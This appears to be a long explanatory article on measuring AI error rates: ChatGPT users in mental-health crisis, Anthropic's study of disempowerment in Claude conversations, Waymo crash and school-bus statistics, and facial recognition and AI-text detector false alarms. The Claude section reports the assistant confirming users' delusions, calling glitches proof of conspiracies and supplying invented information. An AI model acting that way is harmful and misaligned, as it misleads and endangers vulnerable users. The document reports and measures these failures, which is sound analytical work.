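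The 10% is roughly the share of the world's population that used ChatGPT at the time, so the estimate assumes that ChatGPT users are as likely as anyone else to die by suicide. It doesn't account for what ChatGPT told them and is therefore not an estimate of deaths that the chatbot caused. With 1.2 billion users, the same method gives about 2,250 deaths a week, even if every answer has improved.

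It probably also overstates how many of these people told ChatGPT about their intentions. If all 1,500 had been among the 1.2 million users with explicit signs of planning or intent, 1 in 800 of those users would have died within the week. In the US, about 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly one death a year for every 370 adults who report serious suicidal thoughts. People with a plan are in greater danger than people with thoughts, but a weekly risk of 1 in 800 would still be extraordinarily high. More likely, many of those who died had used ChatGPT only for other things or had never mentioned a plan.

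Some did confide in ChatGPT. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told it about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In such cases, the chatbot may be the only one able to respond. Better answers to these users could save many lives even if they seldom work. Preventing 1% of the deaths in Altman's estimate would save about 780 people a year.

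The estimate leaves out people who talked to ChatGPT and are alive partly because of it.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

OpenAI's percentages describe users' states of mind, while Anthropic's study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 also looked at what the chatbot did. Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment, in which an assistant leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

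For beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. In one group of conversations, it told users that ordinary events such as technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". For actions, the rating depended more on the user, and "severe" meant that the user handed many personal decisions over to Claude.

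The researchers then imagined a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and calculated that 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. The table applies the same calculation to their other rates, some of which come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the ratings found | Share of conversations | Conversations a day, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
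| User severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis | 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

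The last two rows are the closest to a count of errors that users acted on. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. The researchers consider these rates a lower bound, because people who regret following the advice may never return to the chat to say so.

The table counts conversations, not people. A rate of 76,000 conversations a day is 532,000 a week. These would involve 532,000 people if each affected user had one such conversation that week, or 76,000 if each had one every day. The study can't show which figure is closer because, to protect privacy, the researchers looked only at single conversations.

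The severe rates are also sensitive to small rating errors. The AI model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe. If the model rated 5% of moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up roughly a quarter of the severe total.

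Averages over all conversations don't show where the risk is. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where problems were rare. If none of those carried a severe risk to beliefs, the rate in the rest would be about 1 in 790 instead of 1 in 1,300. An AI company could lower its average just by attracting more programmers. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind.

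The study also found that the risk rose with the user's vulnerability, and it charted the rate at each level. OpenAI's disclosure gives no such breakdown, although readers of the 1.2 million headline would most want to know how often a chatbot fails its most vulnerable users.

User ratings would be a poor way to find these failures, because people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. Even those who seemed to have acted on a false belief rated the conversation favorably.

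### Users and safeguards by late 2026

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By July it had passed 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early November an OpenAI executive put weekly users at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

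If the shares from October 2025 still applied, 1.8 million people a week would now show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Growth in those two months alone would have added 300,000 people to the first group. But the shares may have changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates could change materially, and it gave no new ones in its February and May 2026 updates.

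A "user" may not be a separate person either. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to an OpenAI study, which acknowledges that people with several accounts or devices can be double-counted. This affects the rate more than the count. If the 800 million users of 2025 were 640 million people, and everyone in crisis used just one account, there would still be 1.2 million people in crisis, but they would be 0.19% of the total instead of 0.15%.

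OpenAI has added safeguards. Parents can get safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT, and in February the company announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact to be alerted if they seem to need support. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes short notes that record warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones. These can help because a request that looks harmless by itself may be concerning if the user mentioned suicide the day before.

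The May update again reported relative gains on difficult tests. Safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. If that means the share of safe responses rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, the earlier share was at most 67%, since the new one can't exceed 100%. In October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability on a different set of long, difficult conversations. The failure rate was therefore under 5% on the October test and, on that reading, at least 33% on the other test before the improvement. Neither rate can be multiplied by the number of users.

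Lawsuits provide a count of alleged severe failures. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits that accused ChatGPT of driving people to suicide or harmful delusions. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental health cases into one proceeding, and lawyers had said they would file more. This count depends on how many families learn of the conversations and decide to sue.

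In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some of the protections OpenAI had promised did not work as described.

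## Robotaxis: fewer crashes per mile and a recall over school buses

Outsiders can calculate an error rate for robotaxis much more easily than for chatbots. US regulators make companies report crashes of driverless cars, and Waymo, the self-driving arm of Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly all of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes (95% fewer) with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures imply about 3 such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

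Over the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The company says no collisions resulted, so these incidents do not show up in its crash rate.

### How Waymo calculates the human baseline

The 3 crashes are a count, but the 58 is an estimate, which Waymo bases on police-reported crashes and official mileage figures for the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, used the same approach when the total was 56.7 million miles. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who also work at Waymo, later published separate human crash rates for freeways.

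A county average is still too crude, because people crash more often in dense districts. Waymo therefore weights each district's human crash rate by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose people crash 5 times per million miles downtown and once per million miles in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, the plain average is 1.8 crashes per million miles. For a robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown, the weighted baseline is 4.2. A fleet with 1 crash per million miles would be 44% below the plain average and 76% below the weighted baseline.

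The comparison also has to count the same kinds of crashes for Waymo and human drivers. For most of this period Waymo had to report even a scrape, while people often don't report accidents to the police. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. For crashes with injuries of any severity, it also adjusts the human rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If Waymo does this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, as the estimate implies, the human rate rises by nearly half. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

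The 95% figure for serious crashes includes no such correction. If the police miss some serious crashes between human drivers, the true reduction is larger.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Dividing Waymo's crashes by its miles and comparing the result with 1.9 would make the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

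Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the official mileage figures are yearly averages. Its cars also often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. But airbags go off in empty cars too, and crashes that set one off were also down 82%. Waymo's cars are newer than average, but this explains little of the gap. The company cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which it had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models.

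With only 3 serious crashes, luck could have affected the result, but not enough to reverse it. A fleet whose long-run average was 9 crashes over this distance would have 3 or fewer about 2% of the time, and even 9 would be 84% below the human baseline.

### The insurance institute's lower figure

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, and 64 of those crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

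| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Any injury (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| All crashes worth reporting to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

Most of the difference between 95% and 68% comes from severity. The IIHS figure includes crashes that only dent a bumper, and Waymo's cars avoid minor crashes less well than serious ones. Other drivers cause many of the minor ones. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often.

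The two reductions in injury crashes are nearly the same, but the crash rates behind them differ. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human count, while Teoh and colleagues left out robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported. Their human baseline also covers whole urban areas without weighting for where Waymo drives. In San Francisco, they found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's baseline there is 6.71, and it would still be about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. The institute's figure for all reportable crashes in San Francisco is also much less favorable to Waymo, at 35% fewer.

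In Austin, the institute found no improvement, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for humans. But Waymo had only just started driving there without human drivers, and its rate comes from two crashes in about 560,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the company now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

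Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so the institute could not calculate their crash rates. Its president, David Harkey, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the federal data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### How many miles a comparison of deaths would need

Waymo includes deaths among its serious crashes but doesn't compare them separately, because it says its cars haven't driven far enough. Human drivers in the US cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. An average driver would therefore cause 2.7 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of having none at all through luck is

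chance of no deaths = e^(−expected deaths) = e^(−2.7) ≈ 7%

Researchers usually want this chance to be 5% or less, which requires enough miles to expect 3 deaths at human drivers' rate. So a company would need 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. After one death it would need about 470 million miles, and after two about 630 million.

A safer fleet can still fail this test through bad luck. The table shows roughly how far a company would have to drive for at least an 80% chance of passing.

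| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed | Most deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 million | 0 |
| 80% | 630 million | 2 |
| 50% | 1.9 billion | 12 |
| 20% | 14 billion | about 124 |

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and drove about 170 million more in the following year. At that pace, driving 14 billion miles would take about 80 years.

The comparison also depends on whether we count deaths or vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, so a record of none or one would already be good evidence that Waymo does better.

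These calculations treat Waymo's fleet as a single, unchanging driver, but the company regularly updates its software. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, points out that most of the miles came from older versions. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that dividing the data by version would leave too few miles for statistical tests. Both are right, so a fault in a new release could do harm long before it changed the overall crash rate.

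### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, with some exceptions on wide or divided roads. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it, close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on October 17. Its filing, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, and the agency concluded that similar incidents had likely happened before.

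Waymo's vehicles had passed stopped school buses many times in Austin. No bus driver had reported these incidents. The city's school district learned of them only when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

On November 20, the district wrote to Waymo about 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In the letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the passes came after November 5, when Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road in the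 morning and afternoon, when school buses run. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* put the count at 20 by early December.

Waymo refused to suspend service but announced a recall on December 5, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already installed the new software on all of them between November 5 and 17, without needing to bring any to a garage.

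Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had programmed the cars to keep out of the way of certain vehicles, including buses. After the release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior, all between September 25 and November 14.

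This explanation may not cover every incident. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stops or slows. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools count nine violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

The violations continued after the recall. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five vehicles with human drivers passed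 the same bus. By mid-January the district's count of Waymo violations had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that a majority happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. Austin's public count rose by only five between the November letter and mid-January, so the agency has probably counted incidents in other places, in later months, or both.

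Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is confidential and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting one.

### Attempts to calculate a rate

Waymo responded to the count of violations with a claim about their rate. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that the company was confident they did better than human drivers, Blad reports. If "thousands" means 3,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be 1 in 2,000 encounters. But the encounters were nationwide and the violations were only those in Austin, so the true rate could be much higher. Peña also did not define an encounter, which could include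 driving past a bus that had not stopped for children.

In a letter to Waymo dated December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The agency's public filing on the recall query doesn't give the answer. The human baseline has the same gap. School transport officials estimate from surveys that US drivers illegally pass stopped buses 42 million times a year, but the total number of encounters is unknown.

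Koopman estimated a rate from the number of cars. Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in Austin had 24 violations, or about 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations in an area of about 700,000 residents, which Koopman puts at around 1 for every 100 residents. By this measure, Waymo's violation rate was roughly 12 times that of human drivers.

But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, so it meets more buses. Waymo's cars drove about 20 million miles in Austin in the 18 months to June 2026, based on mileage figures from Waymo and the IIHS. If Waymo had 200 cars there throughout, each would have driven 68,000 miles a year, more than five times the 12,000 miles of a typical private car.

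The same bus cameras recorded both Waymo's cars and human drivers, which allows a fairer comparison. Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.34% of the 7,000, so it did as well as human drivers if its cars also made up 0.34% of the traffic that met stopped buses. Assuming 560,000 private cars in the area and the mileages above, Waymo's share of the traffic was about 0.2%, which means its cars broke the law about 1.7 times as often as human drivers. This estimate is very rough, and it could change a good deal if the fleet grew during those 18 months or if robotaxis do more of their driving at night, when no school buses run. Still, it suggests that Koopman's method greatly exaggerates the gap, and it doesn't support Waymo's claim to be better.

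Koopman also cites the district's finding that about 98% of people who received one violation did not receive a second that semester, and infers that people learn faster than Waymo's software. Some surely do, but most drivers pass a stopped bus so rarely that few would be caught twice in a semester even if they learned nothing from the ticket.

### One fault in every car

NHTSA can open an investigation without knowing the failure rate. In the same month as the Waymo query, it opened an investigation into a child car seat after five reports of a clip breaking into small pieces. Two weeks earlier, it had opened a recall query into Ford pickups after five owners complained of frozen rear-view cameras and Ford submitted an undisclosed number of reports. A few failures can be enough because every copy of a product has the same design, so others may fail in the same way.

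Waymo's software is also the same in every car. If one car moves out of the way of a stopped school bus when it should wait, other cars with that release will tend to do the same in that situation. When a human driver passes a bus because they are late for work, that is very weak evidence of what the driver behind them will do.

Suppose human drivers in a city, acting independently, pass school buses illegally 100 times a year on average. In most years the total will be between 80 and 120. Now suppose a robotaxi company releases new software once a year, and one release in ten causes 1,000 violations while the rest cause none. The average is again 100 a year, but the violations come from the occasional bad release, so the first few are a warning of hundreds more.

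If the company spots the fault after 20 violations and repairs every car, it prevents the other 980, and its long-run average falls from 100 a year to 2. Police who ticket the first 20 human offenders prevent, at best, those 20 people's later violations. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, faster than any city could retrain its drivers.

This argument for acting on a count holds only if the incidents share a cause and the repair removes it. The violation on January 12 followed a remote assistant's mistake, which the November update could not have fixed. New software can also spread a new fault as quickly as it removes an old one. Waymo says the school bus problem itself began with a change to how its cars made predictions. Exposure is also growing, since Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles.

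A count is a weaker basis for deciding whether to suspend the service during the hours Austin's school district demanded, which make up about a quarter of the week. If Waymo drives a quarter of its Austin miles in those hours, and passengers would otherwise travel the same distance with average human drivers, a suspension would cause roughly one extra injury crash every six weeks, based on Waymo's own crash rates. It would prevent about nine illegal passes over the same period, based on the rate in the district's letter. Weighing the two depends on how likely an illegal pass is to kill a child, which nobody has measured for robotaxis. Koopman also suggests a narrower remedy, routing Waymo's cars away from bus routes and scheduled stops, which could keep most of the safety benefit on other roads.

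### How much better than human drivers

Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product manager, told ABC News in an interview carried by Good Morning America, "I don't think people should expect perfection." Nihalani added that the cars had to obey the rules of the road as well as drive safely. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

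*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies of these expectations with 4,566 participants. People were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. The researchers attribute this to two biases, a general distrust of algorithms and most people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver will see a car with 40% fewer crashes than average as less safe than their own driving.

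That reasoning makes some sense for a person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi, if they are right about their own skill. It doesn't apply to pedestrians, who can't choose who drives the cars on the street. The average driver is the better comparison for them, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison than the average driver. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for British roads that are safer than they would be without such cars. The act itself sets no maximum crash rate, whereas aviation regulators apply numeric limits to some failures.

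Waymo's baseline includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so it doesn't represent careful and competent driving. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. If, for illustration, careful drivers had half as many crashes per mile as the average, Waymo would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes than they do. Its advantage in all reportable crashes, on the IIHS figures, would shrink from 68% to 37%.

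It is easier to compare a robotaxi with an attentive driver in a single incident. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child appeared, so it doesn't consider whether a careful driver would already have slowed down near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave there.

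A fleet could meet the careful-driver standard on average and still fail it in one situation. Koopman wants regulators to apply the standard to each situation separately, so that fewer crashes at intersections could not make up for passing stopped school buses. A careful and competent driver who sees a bus's flashing lights stops and waits until they turn off. Checking a fleet against that standard would require counting how often its cars encounter each situation, starting with how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars meet.

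## Facial recognition and AI-text detectors: false alarms when most people are innocent

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use live facial recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of people they are looking for, and they count every face the cameras scan. When a face is similar enough to one on the list, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. In 2022 the Met put the system's error rate at 0.08% or less, while campaigners put it at 87%.

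The two sides were dividing by different totals. The police cited the false alarm rate, the share of innocent people the system wrongly flags, while the campaigners cited the share of alerts that were wrong. A system's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, so if 87% of alerts are wrong, the precision is 13%.

### A year of scans in London

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarizes the force's latest annual report, which covers the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and gave 10 false alerts, a false alarm rate of 0.0003%, or about 1 in 300,000. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The deployments led to 962 arrests, none after a false alert.

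Figures for the calendar year 2025 also allow an estimate of precision. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces and that 0.56% of alerts were false. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts that year, so there must have been about 2,140 alerts.

Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, adds a figure that the police don't emphasize. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, writes that 925 people were stopped in 2025 without any further action, nearly as many as the 1,130 arrested. (South West Londoner gives 1,010 arrests.)

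| Measure for 2025 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 12 ÷ 3,500,000 faces | 0.0003% |
| Share of alerts that were wrong | 12 ÷ 2,140 alerts | 0.56% |
| Share of stops with no further action | 925 ÷ 2,055 stops | 45% |
| Arrests per face scanned | 1,130 ÷ 3,500,000 faces | 0.03% |

At most 12 of the 925 people were misidentified. The system identified the rest correctly, but the police had no reason to arrest them. Watchlists include people who must obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The Met counts the other 27 stops as successes in its accuracy figures. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

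For a passer-by, the relevant figure is the false alarm rate, which is the chance of a false alert on one scan. If errors were random, a commuter who passes a camera 500 times a year would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 600. But errors probably aren't random, because someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may trigger repeated alerts, while most people will never trigger one.

### The trials in which most alerts were wrong

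Big Brother Watch (2023) counted 175 matches between the first trial in 2016 and May 2023, and 150 of them (about 85%) were false. The Met's figure at the time was 1 false alert per 6,000 faces, or 0.017%.

The campaigners' total doesn't show when the errors happened. In their own list of deployments, 95 of the 150 false alerts came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. From January 2022 to May 2023, the list shows 16 correct alerts and 3 false ones, so 16% of the alerts were wrong, though Big Brother Watch doubts that the police confirmed every match they recorded as correct. The two sides had already counted from different dates in 2022. According to Biometric Update's *Campaign groups demand new London police boss end facial recognition use*, campaigners said that 87% of alerts since 2016 were wrong, while the Met's figures gave 36% for its trials since February 2020.

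*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) analyzed 42 facial recognition alerts from six observed deployments. Officers dismissed 16 alerts as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had identified 8 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

A researcher can report from this record that 38% of alerts were false (the 16 that officers dismissed), that 64% of completed stops were mistakes, or that 81% of alerts never led to a confirmed match. In 2018, the Met told the BBC that it did not consider wrong matches to be false positives at all, because officers checked every alert (The Washington Times, 2018).

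### Why a tiny false alarm rate can still make most alerts wrong

Suppose 1 million people walk past a camera, and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognizes 80% of those, which gives 80 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 999,900 people, which gives about 1,000 false alerts. Only 80 of the roughly 1,080 alerts are correct, a precision of 7%, even though the system correctly leaves 99.9% of innocent people unflagged.

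This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a person is on the watchlist once the system has flagged them:

precision = (share on watchlist × hit rate) ÷ (share on watchlist × hit rate + share not on watchlist × false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognizes. It stays at 80% in the next table, while the other two numbers change.

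| False alarm rate | People on watchlist, per million | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 100 | 80 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 19% |

A facial recognition system can have a low false alarm rate even when most of its alerts are wrong. At Oxford Circus on February 27, 2020, cameras scanned 8,600 faces and gave seven false alerts and one correct one. The false alarm rate was 0.08%, but 87.5% of the alerts were wrong.

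By 2025, false alerts had fallen from about 1 in 1,200 faces at Oxford Circus to 1 in 290,000, while correct alerts had risen from 1 in 8,600 to about 1 in 1,600. The Oxford Circus rates are imprecise because they come from one afternoon with eight alerts, but the drop in false alerts is so large that it must account for most of the improvement.

Better software and a strict threshold probably both helped. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, commenting on operational tests published in 2023, noted a substantial improvement in accuracy and a very low false alarm rate when the Met's system used a threshold of 0.6 or higher. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more people on the watchlist. According to Garbett, the watchlists have grown too. A longer list should produce more correct alerts, but it also increases the number of people an innocent passer-by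 could be mistaken for.

The last row of the table resembles a recent trial by the British Transport Police at London railway stations. By June 2026 the force's cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alarm rate was about as low as the Met's, but the only alert was wrong. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by late September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

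Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, did much better. They scanned 470,000 faces, led to 173 arrests and gave one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Croydon and railway systems wrongly flagged almost the same share of people, so no one could have told from the false alarm rate alone which of them was finding suspects.

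Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Met plans permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December 2026. At the 2025 rate, scanning 100 million faces a year in London would produce about 340 false alerts instead of 12. Precision would stay the same if the new crowds contained the same proportion of people on the watchlist as before.

### Which people the system wrongly flags

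The Met's annual report lists ten people who triggered false alerts, eight of whom were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025).

Whether it is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black and the system was equally likely to falsely flag people of any race, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people in about one such year in 18. If a quarter were black, this would happen in only about one such year in 2,400. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards with a smaller share of white residents than the London average, so the racial mix of the crowds may have differed considerably from that of London's population.

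The published false alarm rate of 1 in 300,000 is an average, which can conceal a large difference in risk between groups. If a quarter of the 3 million faces belonged to black people, the rate was about 1 in 94,000 for them and about 1 in 1.1 million for everyone else. These estimates are rough because there were so few errors, but a test that finds no significant difference between groups doesn't show that their risks are equal.

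Such a gap can appear even when the software is not at fault. If many people on the watchlist are black, black passers-by have more potential lookalikes on it. More scanning in their neighborhoods also gives them more chances of a false alert, even if the false-alert rate per face is the same.

Laboratory tests can measure group differences more precisely. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face after a crime. This software is a different product from the Met's live system, and its error rates are per search rather than per passer-by. At a lower threshold setting, the software wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Among black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

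If 80% of the faces searched were white, 10% Asian and 10% black, the overall false alarm rate would be about 1%. That is roughly 25 times the rate for white people and a tenth of the rate for black women.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a biased facial recognition system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The forces accepted more false matches in return for more leads, and those false matches disproportionately affected women, young people and ethnic minorities.

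The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* adds that the ministry has asked for an inspection and that police are confident their training and procedures protect the public from the bias.

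For live cameras, a strict threshold seems to reduce the differences between demographic groups. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a test of another company's system at three thresholds. The differences were not statistically significant at the two stricter ones.

### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

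Universities faced the same problem when Turnitin, which makes software that checks student work for plagiarism, added an AI-text detector in April 2023. Turnitin claimed a false alarm rate of 1%. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched the detector off that August. Its *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) explains that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so at a 1% rate the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

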